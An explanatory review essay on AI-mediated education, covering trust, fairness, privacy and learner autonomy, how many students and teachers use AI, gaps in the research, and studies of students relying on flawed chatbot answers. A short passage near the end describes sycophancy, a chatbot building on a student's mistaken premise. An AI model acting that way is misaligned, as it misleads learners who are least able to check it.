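# Trust, fairness, privacy and learner autonomy when AI mediates education

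## What does it mean for AI to mediate learning?

AI mediation in education means that an AI system carries, shapes or replaces an exchange between a learner and a teacher, a classmate, study material or an institution. Examples include a chatbot that explains a poem, software that drafts a teacher's comments, and software that ranks pupils by how likely they are to drop out. An AI program that plans school bus routes does not mediate education, because it plays no part in any exchange with a learner.

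"Mediation" is an old term in learning theory. Followers of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky hold that people always learn through something, such as language, a diagram or another person's hints, and that a new tool reorganises the activity as well as helping it along. Niari (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, applies this idea to AI in group work and argues that researchers have mostly treated AI as a neutral instrument for teaching one student at a time. The classic product of that research is the intelligent tutoring system, a program that keeps a model of what a student knows and fits its feedback to it. By contrast, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, are trained on text to produce text, so they will respond on almost any subject. Students can also use them without their school's involvement.

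### One essay in four places

Suppose that Dana, who is sixteen, has three weeks to write an essay on the causes of the French Revolution.

Dana begins by asking a chatbot why the price of bread mattered so much in 1789. She also pastes in her opening paragraph and asks for an outline. The chatbot's input is whatever she types, and its output is an explanation and the outline. Only Dana reads these, although the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy. If she had used a tutoring system from her school, the input would also have included her past answers, and her teacher could probably have looked up the results.

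Dana then hands in a first draft. Her teacher has ninety drafts to read and gives each one to an LLM with the marking guide. The LLM returns comments and a provisional grade, and the teacher reads both and changes some of the wording. When Dana gets the comments under her teacher's name, she cannot tell which sentences the teacher wrote and which came from the LLM. The teacher may also open a dashboard, which turns log-in times, exercises and past marks into charts and warnings that usually only the teacher sees. Niari worries that dashboards reduce complicated social activity to a few indicators, which then shape what a teacher notices.

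AI can also come between teacher and student through the lesson. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on one of the first randomised controlled trials of AI in teaching. The trial found that AI can undermine learning, and students described the AI-assisted classes as less interesting and enjoyable.

Next the class splits into groups to discuss second drafts on an online forum. Software forms the groups using students' past marks and records of who took part in earlier discussions. During the discussion, it processes every post, shows the teacher how many each student has written and sends the group prompts, which might invite a quiet member to comment. Nobody in Dana's group of four learns why the software put them together. Niari argues that such systems influence who speaks, what the group attends to and how its members weigh each other's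 claims.

Dana submits the final version to the school's online platform, where an AI detector estimates whether an AI wrote it. A teacher or administrator sees the estimate, but Dana hears of it only if somebody decides to act on it. If she wrote the essay herself, a flag is a false positive. Another system then combines her mark, her attendance and the fact that she was a day late into a risk score for dropping out, which a counsellor sees. The score relies on indirect measures of things that nobody can observe directly. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024) point out in *The Ethics of AI in Education* that labels such as "student engagement" always oversimplify what they stand for, and that bias can enter when, for example, one school district marks more strictly than another.

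Dana read everything the chatbot produced. By the end, though, she may not know that an output about her exists. She can doubt an explanation on her own screen, check it or ask again, but she can't correct a score that only a counsellor sees.

### How many students and teachers use AI

The broadest figures on students come from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 students took in 2025. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports from the same results that 86% had used one for at least one of the schoolwork purposes PISA asked about. About one student in five uses AI for schoolwork almost every day, according to *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA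 report.

*More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that the share of US students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December. Middle and high school pupils drove the rise, while college use stayed fairly level (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,017 teenagers surveyed in spring 2026 used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo. Research on purpose-built tutors therefore covers a fairly small part of how American teenagers use AI for schoolwork.

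The figures for teachers are less consistent. In the OECD's 2024 teacher survey, 36% of lower secondary teachers in OECD countries used AI, and the share within Europe ranged from 14% in France to 52% in Albania (Euronews, 2025). In Singapore it was around 75% (OECD, *Teaching for today's world*). In the United States, a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, found that 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year (GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026). But Gallup's figure for the following year was 59% of school educators (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026).

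A real fall of that size seems unlikely, particularly since Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reported that educators' use held steady over the past year. More likely, the surveys used different questions and samples. The choice of question can change the result considerably. In one school district studied in American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), 94% of educators used AI in some capacity, but 56% used it regularly.

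The same district's educators used AI more for planning lessons and writing to parents than for grading, feedback or analysing student work. The OECD found something similar in one of the school systems in its 2024 teacher survey, where reviewing data on students' participation or performance (24%) and marking work (18%) were among teachers' least common uses of AI. Teachers do use AI to draft comments like those on Dana's essay, but less often than headline figures on "teachers using AI" might suggest. All these surveys also count only the AI use that people know about, so they could capture Dana's use of the chatbot but would miss the risk score.

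### Trust, fairness, privacy and autonomy

The education researcher Wayne Holmes and nine colleagues surveyed people in their field and drew up a framework that covers the usual ethical concerns. Holmes (2022) summarises its three foundations in *Ethics of AI in Education*. The ethics of data covers consent, privacy and ownership. The ethics of computation covers bias, transparency and trust. The ethics of education covers matters that a general code for AI would miss: what the learning is for, which teaching methods a system builds in, what happens to the teacher's role and how much power teachers have over students. Further problems arise where the foundations overlap, and Holmes judged the ethics of algorithms in educational settings the least developed of these areas. A question mark at the centre of the framework's diagram represents issues that nobody has identified yet. Holmes also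 remarked on how little the field had published about ethics.

Trust, fairness, privacy and autonomy all appear in this literature, but each word covers several things that can come apart in practice.

**Trust** is the willingness to rely on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. *Teachers' Role in Fostering Digital Trust* (Zammit, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commonly cited 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people rely on automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterised by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because Dana would hardly need to trust the chatbot's account of bread prices if she could check it at a glance or if nothing depended on the essay.

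Trustworthiness differs from trust because it depends on whether a system or person deserves to be relied on. Students may trust a fluent chatbot more than they should, or reject a sound tool because they do not understand it. Schools should want calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this only if they know which outputs were right. More trust is therefore not automatically better, and a survey showing that students trust AI does not show whether that trust is deserved. AI can also affect trust between people. The detector's number may change how far the teacher trusts Dana, and Dana may think less of the teacher if the teacher believes it.

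**Fairness** also has several meanings. A detector that wrongly flags essays by students writing in a second language more often than essays by native speakers fails at group fairness, which requires that errors, scores or the quality of help do not differ unjustifiably between groups of students (people disagree about which errors to compare). Procedural fairness concerns how the school reaches its decision. The school should follow consistent steps, explain them and let Dana contest the result, perhaps by showing her earlier drafts. Perceived fairness is whether the people affected judge the decision fair, and they can be mistaken. Dana might be content with a generous mark from a grading system that marks other groups down. Group fairness does not guarantee procedural fairness, since a detector could err at the same rate in every group and an innocent student could still have no way to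 appeal.

Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues note that statistically unbiased data can still lead to decisions that are biased in the legal or moral sense, because the data accurately record past inequality. A dropout model built on such data could predict well and still perpetuate that inequality.

**Privacy** includes both data security, which is what people usually think of, and social privacy. Data security means keeping stored records from hackers and others with no right to them. These records can be intimate. Holmes lists students' competencies, misconceptions and inferred emotional states among the data that educational AI collects. But a student may care at least as much about social privacy, which is control over what teachers and classmates learn about her struggles and feelings. A secure dashboard that works as intended can still show her teacher that she needed eleven attempts at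 an exercise, or show her group that she has contributed least.

**Learner autonomy** has three senses here: consent, meaning a learner's choice over whether and how AI is used; control over the course of study, such as what to read next; and the ability to learn without the system. General codes for AI mostly address choice. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues adopt a principle from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that AI should not impair people's freedom to choose and decide. That is too narrow for education, because the three senses can conflict. A student who chooses to ask a chatbot for every outline may be losing the ability to make one, while a compulsory tutor that withholds answers may build that ability even though it overrides her choice.

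### Why education is a special case

Most adults can stop using an app they dislike. Dana is a minor, so others consent for her, and Holmes asks how school pupils could give genuinely informed consent to such tools, or opt out of the way a large dataset represents them. Dana also has to attend school, and Zammit and colleagues argue that where participation is compulsory, trust in a tool is inseparable from whether students think the institution is acting responsibly. When Holmes wrote, there was little outside scrutiny, and a school could deploy an AI system as part of normal teaching with no ethical oversight.

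Schools seem better able to impose AI on students than to keep them from using it. Common Sense Media found that 44% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on an AI tool on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used a personal device to get around it.

The teacher's power over grades makes it harder for Dana to object. If she wants to dispute the detector's flag or ask for less monitoring, she must often raise it with the person who will mark her next essay. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she agrees.

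An employer who asks for a report generally benefits if AI helps to write a good one, but a teacher sets an essay on the French Revolution so that students will learn to weigh causes and build an argument. When students can use AI, even an excellent essay no longer proves that they have learned to do this. In PISA, students who used AI for tasks such as summarising, drafting or research scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, a gap that the OECD equates to around a year of schooling. This does not show that AI caused the gap, which the OECD cautions may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it, as Hong reports. Students themselves seem unsure whether AI helps them learn. Of the American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 66% told Common Sense Media that it helps them understand the work, and 39% felt that they were missing out on learning when they used it to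 complete assignments.

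## How much has been studied, and why so little?

Papers about AI in education often describe its ethics as underexplored, and one frequently cited figure seems to support this. It comes from *Systematic review of research on artificial intelligence applications in higher education* (Zawacki-Richter, Marín and colleagues, 2019). A systematic review searches databases by stated rules and reads every paper that qualifies. This one started with 2,656 records and ended with 146 journal articles from 2007 to 2018. By the reviewers' count, two of the 146 (1.4%) reflected critically on the ethics, challenges and risks of AI in education, which they called "stunningly low".

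Only one of those two articles is about ethics in the usual sense. The other points out that many public institutions lack the time and money that AI-based methods require. The ethics article, from 2007, is about online learning supported by software agents, and privacy is one of its concerns. Its author worried that the software would learn students' learning styles and capabilities, which many students would not want others to know, and that instructors might discriminate against students as a result.

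Many of the other articles could have raised ethical questions. Fifty-eight used machine learning to profile students or make predictions, and 23 of those were about dropping out. One study trained its models on the records of 25,224 first-year students at an American university, including their sex, ethnicity and student loans. Researchers mostly wanted to know how accurate such models were.

Aras Bozkurt and colleagues came to a similar view in a 2021 review of research from 1970 to 2020. The main topics included adaptive learning, algorithms for online courses and the use of AI-generated data, but ethics was almost absent.

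Both reviews stop before chatbots reached most classrooms, so they cannot show whether the area is still underexplored. "Underexplored" could also mean that few papers mention a concern, that few collect data on it, or that few measure what people do or what harm they suffer rather than what they think.

### Most concerns now get a mention

Many papers now mention the ethics of AI in education. Yu and Yu (2023), in *Qualitative and quantitative analyses of artificial intelligence ethics in education*, mapped 880 records on the subject. Their bibliometric study analyses who publishes and who cites whom. It doesn't show how much each paper says about ethics, so the number of serious treatments is probably well below 880. Even a fraction of that number would still suggest that the subject is being discussed.

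Reviews have multiplied too. *A meta systematic review of artificial intelligence in higher education* covers 66 reviews published between 2018 and July 2023, and still finds that ethics, methods and context need more attention. In medical education, *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence* reports that publications have increased noticeably since 2022.

The number of studies found depends heavily on the search. Gouseti, James and colleagues (2024), in *The ethics of using AI in K-12 education*, analysed 25 peer-reviewed studies from 2010 to 2023. ("K-12" is the American term for the school years before college.) Wieczorek, Hosseini and Gordijn (2025), in *Unpacking the ethics of using AI in primary and secondary education*, reviewed nearly the same subject over a shorter period, 2016 to 2023, but included 48 sources. The reviews presumably differed in their search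 terms and in what they counted as a study. Privacy, at least, is a standard concern, raised in 36 of the 48 sources.

Some of the growth is in research on a neighbouring subject, how to teach AI ethics. *Fostering responsible AI literacy* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 publications on teaching it in schools, dating from 2014 to March 2025. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education* (Antonenko, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of teaching it to university students, dating from 2021 to May 2025. A search for "AI", "ethics" and "education" tends to return this work along with research on AI's effects. Lessons about biased algorithms may well be worthwhile, but research on them doesn't show whether the software that grades pupils is biased.

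### Fewer papers collect data

Wieczorek and colleagues' figure for privacy is the number of sources that raise the issue, not the number that found a system had violated anyone's privacy. They sorted the literature's arguments into 17 themes, four about benefits and 13 about concerns. They gave every argument equal weight and did not judge whether it was valid, which is common practice in reviews of ethics. Some of the arguments are poorly supported. One source says that AI will help teachers improve their practice but gives no further reasoning. Another says that AI cuts the carbon footprint of schooling but does not count the AI's own footprint. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that the field needs empirical research as well as closer work with ethical theory.

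*A Systematic Review of Ai Ethics in Education* (2025), which covers 34 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to 2024, also reports gaps in empirical validation and in the range of countries studied. The medical education review found so many review articles that it describes the field as focused more on synthesising existing knowledge than on conducting empirical studies. A review takes less time to produce than a year of classroom observation, so the literature can grow quickly without adding much to what is known about students.

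Still, the claim that few papers collect data is weaker than it was. Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2025), in *Educators' reflections on AI-automated feedback in higher education*, found 37 empirical studies from 2014 to 2024 on only one use of AI in one part of the education system. There are now also large surveys of how students and teachers use AI and what worries them. The claim seems to hold better for schools than for universities, and for the effects of AI than for opinions about it.

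### Fewer still measure behaviour or harm

Most of the evidence that Alghamdi and Alghizzi reviewed was short-term or consisted of subjective evaluations. Only a few studies followed people over time or used controlled comparisons. The review probably overstates how much of the research relies on opinion, because they were studying teachers' perspectives and searched for phrases like "teacher perspectives on AI". But the weakness they describe is real. A teacher may sincerely report that she checks every AI comment before it reaches a student, while a log of her edits might show that she doesn't.

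The largest recent count of stronger studies comes from Stanford University, in the November edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026). Their repository of research relevant to schools held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, and they judged that 52 papers offered strong causal evidence. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* for Education Week, reported the review's broad message that some uses of AI look more promising than others, but almost all come with caveats.

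Many of the 1,686 papers besides the 52 tried to test cause and effect, although the repository also includes descriptive studies and literature reviews, which do not. Of the 868 papers considered for the November edition, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning them at random. An LLM screened the papers first, then researchers read 97 and accepted 32. Almost a quarter of the newer papers therefore used a design that can test causes, but under 4% met the reviewers' standard for doing it well.

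The total of 52 may also be too low. The repository consists mainly of preprints (papers posted before peer review), and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss journal articles and that the LLM may wrongly screen out relevant studies. The number is growing fast. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found 20 such papers published through September 2025, and the other 32 came from the next nine months.

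The growth has brought less evidence on trust, fairness and privacy, though, than these totals suggest. Walker and colleagues sort outcomes into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic outcomes, and social-emotional outcomes, with no category for privacy or fair treatment. They found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces educational inequality. Their finding about students' trust in AI comes from an experiment with 42 American undergraduates. It measured how credible students rated the AI, which is different from whether they relied on it when it was right.

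One part of learner autonomy is better studied. If autonomy includes the ability to learn without the system, then any experiment that takes the AI away and tests students on their own measures it. The Stanford review includes a fair number of these experiments, with students in several countries, but it files them under learning, and someone who searched only for papers on "ethics" could easily miss them. There is much less evidence on the other two senses of autonomy, consent and control over the course of study.

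### Relevant work in other fields

Some researchers would argue that the gap is smaller than education reviews suggest, because much of the relevant work belongs to other fields. Learning analytics (the collection and analysis of data about learners) and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have dealt with control, privacy and trust for years, often without using the word "ethics".

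*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 108 papers on systems designed around their users' needs. It compared the systems on two scales, one for how much the computer does automatically and one for how much control people keep. A fully automated grading system is high on the first scale and low on the second, while a system that recommends exercises but lets the student choose can be high on both. This framework describes learner autonomy more precisely than most general statements of principle do.

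Their results support the objection only in part. They found some consideration of human control, but limited involvement of end users, including learners, in the design. They recommend that students in particular help decide how much a system automates.

Computer scientists have built technical protections. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability in educational AI. In federated learning, for instance, each student's data stay on a local device and only model updates are sent to a central server. Machine unlearning removes the influence of a particular student's data from a model after training. Other researchers attack the systems to find leaks. One group used a system's charts of a student's knowledge to help infer whether the model had been trained on that student's data. Other work aims to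 reduce differences in how well models predict the performance of different groups of learners.

This is empirical research on fairness and privacy in educational software, but researchers usually test a model on a dataset. A method could pass such a test and still make little difference to a student if, for example, the school shares the results too widely. Yu and colleagues note that privacy methods tend to protect one stage, such as training or storage, and guarantee little about the decisions that follow.

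Research on AI ethics outside education has some better measures of trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, published between 2018 and 2025. It lists seven that measured reliance behaviour, for example by recording how often a participant's answer agreed with the AI's. Education researchers could use this approach if they also record when the AI was right. However, 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness, and five of the other nine used surveys, so this research also relies partly on opinion.

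A related objection is that "underexplored" is partly a convention of academic introductions. Wieczorek and colleagues call AI ethics in schools underexplored in an introduction that lists six related reviews, though none of the six answers exactly their question. One covers only LLMs, for example, and two concern higher education. Alfredo and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had comprehensively and systematically reviewed their subject. Yu and colleagues call earlier surveys high-level or fragmented. Authors need to show that their paper adds something, and they can nearly always define a subject narrowly enough that no one has reviewed it before.

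Three introductions are too few to show how common the habit is, but they suggest that readers should give little weight to the word by itself and look for a count. The objection refutes the claim that few papers mention these concerns, and it somewhat weakens the claim that few collect data. It is much weaker evidence that researchers have measured what happens to students.

### Possible reasons for the gap

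The separation between research communities can explain why relevant work is hard to find and, in part, why some studies don't exist. In Zawacki-Richter and colleagues' review, 61 of the 146 first authors worked in computer science departments and only 13 had an education background. Just one study was purely qualitative. Someone trained to build prediction models will naturally report their accuracy, and may have no easy way to find out what a counsellor does with a prediction. The review also left out conference papers, although computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences. Mehrotra and colleagues blame the lack of validation in their field partly on too little collaboration between disciplines and partly on a shortage of real-world data.

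Companies' control over their products could account for some of that shortage, though no one seems to have tested this directly in education. Researchers can still run trials of closed products, for example by giving half a class access to ChatGPT and comparing the two halves. Several studies in the Stanford review did something like this with ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. But a researcher who wants to know how a vendor calculates a dropout score, or what it does with the data, needs the cooperation of the vendor or the school. Companies sometimes take part in research, as when Google's LearnLM team co-authored a study of an eight-week trial of its Gemini model in mathematics lessons. Closed systems may therefore explain the lack of evidence about Dana's risk score, but not a lack of evidence about her chatbot.

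Consent rules for minors are another plausible obstacle, though they probably make school research slower and more expensive without preventing it. The Stanford reviews found roughly the pattern one would expect if the rules mattered a great deal, with many studies of university students and few of school pupils. The March edition contained no strong causal study of students in American schools, and most of the newer studies of student-facing tools took place after secondary school. But five of the newer studies were set in American schools, and others involved 770 high school students in Taiwan and 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 in Germany, where data protection is strict.

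The same pattern could arise because university students are convenient to recruit. A professor can recruit from her own course, and the samples are often small. Four of the experiments that Walker and colleagues accepted had 20, 22, 24 and 42 students. Another study's 199 college students came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Convenience and consent rules probably both play a part, but the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

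Relying on volunteers is a particular problem for these topics because it largely removes the conditions that make trust and privacy difficult at school, such as compulsory attendance and a teacher's authority. An adult volunteer can leave the experiment, and the experimenter usually has no power over her grades. Such a study may show quite well whether students notice an AI's mistakes, but much less about whether a sixteen-year-old would dare to challenge a teacher who believed the AI.

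The length of studies also limits what they can find. Fesler and colleagues say much of the research takes place under constrained conditions, and give a single 20-minute experiment as an example. Twenty minutes may be enough to see whether a student accepts a wrong answer, but it is far too short to see whether she becomes dependent on the tool or stops confiding in her teacher. Two American studies in the November edition found learning gains that lasted until a follow-up test, but that test came only three days to a week later. Zawacki-Richter and colleagues found that trials of tutoring systems before chatbots usually lasted only a course or a semester, and that researchers did not allow for the possibility that students were responding to the novelty. The Taiwanese experiment, which ran for five months, shows that longer studies are feasible.

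Researchers also tend to measure what schools already measure. Four of the five outcome categories in the Stanford review are academic. Test scores are easy to obtain and compare, but there is no standard test for loss of privacy, and the harm might appear only years later. This may be starting to change, since the number of strong causal papers with social-emotional outcomes rose from three to 11 between the review's two editions. However, the well-being studies tested apps designed to support well-being, so they provide little evidence of how ordinary use of AI for schoolwork affects students.

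Wieczorek offers a different explanation in *Using ethical scenarios to explore the future of artificial intelligence*. Researchers had to study imagined cases because many educational AI tools were still under development. This was a reasonable explanation for tools that schools had yet to adopt, and it may still hold for some of them, but it cannot explain a lack of research on chatbots, which students already use widely.

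Finally, journals may have favored positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All 39 meta-analyses of AI in education had found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious conceptual and statistical flaws. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions. This is weak evidence about the AI, because the extra teaching alone could explain the difference.

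O'Neill's audit, which is about learning, also found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. A researcher deciding how to spend the next year would notice what editors want, though a call for papers doesn't prevent anyone from submitting a study of surveillance or unfair grading. If studies of harm are less likely to be started or published, the small number of harms in the literature is weak evidence that harm is rare.

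## Do students rely on AI help only when it is right?

Researchers often measure trust by asking students to rate how reliable or dependable an AI tool seems. These ratings mean little unless we also know how often the tool is right. Six out of seven would be a sensible score for a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes in the subject, but a worrying one for a chatbot that is wrong half the time. The Hechinger Report described an experiment in which students used ChatGPT for school maths problems and it answered correctly only half the time. Its arithmetic was wrong in 8% of cases and its method in 42%.

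Ratings may also be a poor guide to what students do. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted human experts more than AI but went to AI more often because it was available at two in the morning and nobody judged them for asking. One knew that AI makes mistakes and still used it "way more than I probably should". Eight people's accounts of their own habits can't show how common this is. But if Dana is like them, making her more sceptical of the chatbot might not make her use it less.

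### Two rates instead of one score

Measuring calibrated reliance takes two rates: the share of the AI's right answers that a student accepts, and the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice, which lowers the second rate, and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, which lowers the first.

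Suppose an AI tutor answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One student accepts every answer, so she accepts 100% of the right answers and rejects 0% of the wrong ones. Another accepts 72 of the 80 right answers (90%) and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%). He rejects eight right answers but accepts only five wrong ones, while she accepts all 20.

Measuring only how often a student agrees with the AI would miss most of this. The second student agrees with the tutor on 77 questions out of 100. Someone who accepted 77 answers at random would agree just as often, but would on average reject only 23% of the wrong ones. Counting all the good decisions is not much better. If the tutor got 95 out of 100 questions right, the student who accepts everything would make the right decision 95% of the time without judging any of the answers.

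### What students do with wrong answers

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested 177 college students and adult learners with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The researchers had programmed it to make specific factual errors. Learners could consult an online textbook and search the internet, and they earned a small bonus for using a button under each response to report problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error. They answered 25–30% of the affected practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

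Some learners may have doubted an answer without pressing the button, so 15% could understate how many errors they noticed. The practice scores still suggest that most errors went unnoticed. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a difference would have to be large to halve the scores. Dana also has no financial incentive to look for mistakes.

That study gives a figure only for wrong answers, but two others report enough to calculate a rate for right answers too. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students used GPT-4 for quiz questions in autumn 2023. GPT-4's errors occurred naturally, in 17.8% of the conversations. Students followed 131 of the 212 right and relevant answers, and did not follow 26 of the 56 wrong ones.

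*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a data science course. Students drafted a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misread what the results would mean. An on-screen note warned that AI can make mistakes. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half just accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason.

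| | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Example: student who accepts everything | 100% | 0% |
| Example: selective student | 90% | 75% |
| Zheng and colleagues: quiz help, 2023 | 62% | 46% |
| Tao and colleagues: accept or reject only | 81% | 35% |
| Tao and colleagues: with written reasons | 86% | 59% |

The quiz students barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, following 62% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. These figures are rough, because another model, GPT-4o, did the labelling and agreed with human experts in just over 85% of the cases checked. In 17 of the 30 conversations where a student followed a wrong answer, the student still got the question right, which raises doubts about some of the labels. Even when students followed a right answer, they reached the correct result only 65 times out of 131.

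In the writing experiment, 20 of the 65 students who only had to click accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute. Having to write a reason cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41% without reducing acceptance of sound ones. But many of the reasons were superficial ("extra evidence always nice"), so it's unclear how much the requirement made students think and how much it just slowed them down. It was also an anonymous class exercise, so students had little to lose by accepting a bad suggestion and might take more care over work that counts.

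Most of the learners in these studies were adults. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a way to plant errors in chatbots that children set up themselves. If a separate model rated a child's set-up as unclear, vague or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to keep them fluent but make them materially wrong, and the interface did not show that it had done so. Children who wrote poorer set-ups saw more errors, so it would be unfair to compare children by the number of errors they noticed.

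### Wrong help does not always harm learning

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved significantly, and by more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the task, felt more confused and rated the feedback as less accurate. The researchers think these learners spotted the errors and thought harder as a result.

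An earlier study, *Math Education with Large Language Models* by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, had a similar result. People learned more from incorrect LLM explanations than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations.

Errors may even be useful if learners expect them. In *Beyond the AI Tutor*, Kumar, Vincentius and Mu (2026) had adults solve SAT-level maths problems and gave some participants two AI "peers". They told these participants that one peer tended to slip in arithmetic and the other to misunderstand concepts. People who had both a tutor and these peers scored highest on a later test without help. However, only 315 of the 614 people recruited passed the attention and authenticity checks. This was about half the sample the researchers wanted, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

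These results conflict less with the statistics experiment than they first appear to. Students can easily notice that a tutor is unreliable if it is always wrong, and they were warned about the AI peers' particular weaknesses. The statistics chatbot, however, gave all its answers in the same confident tone. Wrong help probably does the most harm when it comes from a source that is usually right, and most students now get wrong help from such sources.

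### Knowledge, confidence and fluent wording

The evidence mostly supports the expectation that students who know more are better at catching errors. In the maths feedback experiment, students with more prior knowledge were better at recognising when feedback was wrong.

A smaller study complicates this. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with AI hints, six of which were wrong. Students who rated their own programming knowledge more highly did better on a combined measure of good decisions (r = 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did those who were more confident in their programming and those who enjoy thinking hard about problems. Students with higher self-rated knowledge rejected fewer of the correct hints (r = −0.44), but knowledge had no significant relationship with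 accepting the wrong ones. In this sample, knowledge seems to have helped students recognise good advice more than bad, although with only 50 people the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the wrong hints.

Students who accepted more wrong hints tended to report more trust in the assistant after the task (r = 0.44). Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which each accepted hint builds trust, and greater trust leads to less checking. A simpler possibility is that students who never noticed the errors had no reason to rate the assistant lower. General trust in AI before the task did not predict who would accept wrong hints. That fits the simpler explanation, though a loop could also begin during the task.

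Other studies also link trust with missed errors. In the statistics experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with higher trust were less likely to reach the right answer, while those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. Distrust is still not a good policy in general, because a student who distrusts everything will also reject good answers.

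In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) warn that students may mistake fluency for reliability. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners were better at detecting logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers. When it always expressed uncertainty, they adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that sounds unsure of everything doesn't help students decide which answers to doubt, which may explain the mixed effects.

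### Why beginners are worst placed to check

To check an explanation, Dana needs some of the knowledge she is asking for. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, told Stevens News that some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may notice no conflict, or may notice one because her own belief is wrong.

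*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied beginners in machine learning, argues that they struggle to ask good questions, pick out what is relevant and verify the answers they get. It also argues that sycophancy, the tendency of an LLM to agree with its user, is particularly harmful to them. If Dana's question assumes that the Revolution began because the king raised the price of bread, a sycophantic chatbot may build on the mistake.

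*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than simply raising it. It describes a pattern in which people new to AI tend to reject it, those with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. The statistics study does not fit this pattern neatly, because people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject. A lesson on how chatbots invent references might prompt Dana to look one up, but it would not help her judge whether an argument about grain prices makes sense.

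Li suggests withholding the chatbot until students have learned the basics. This seems sensible for a course with a teacher, but it is little use to someone who turned to a chatbot because she had no other help.

### More accurate tutors and rarer errors

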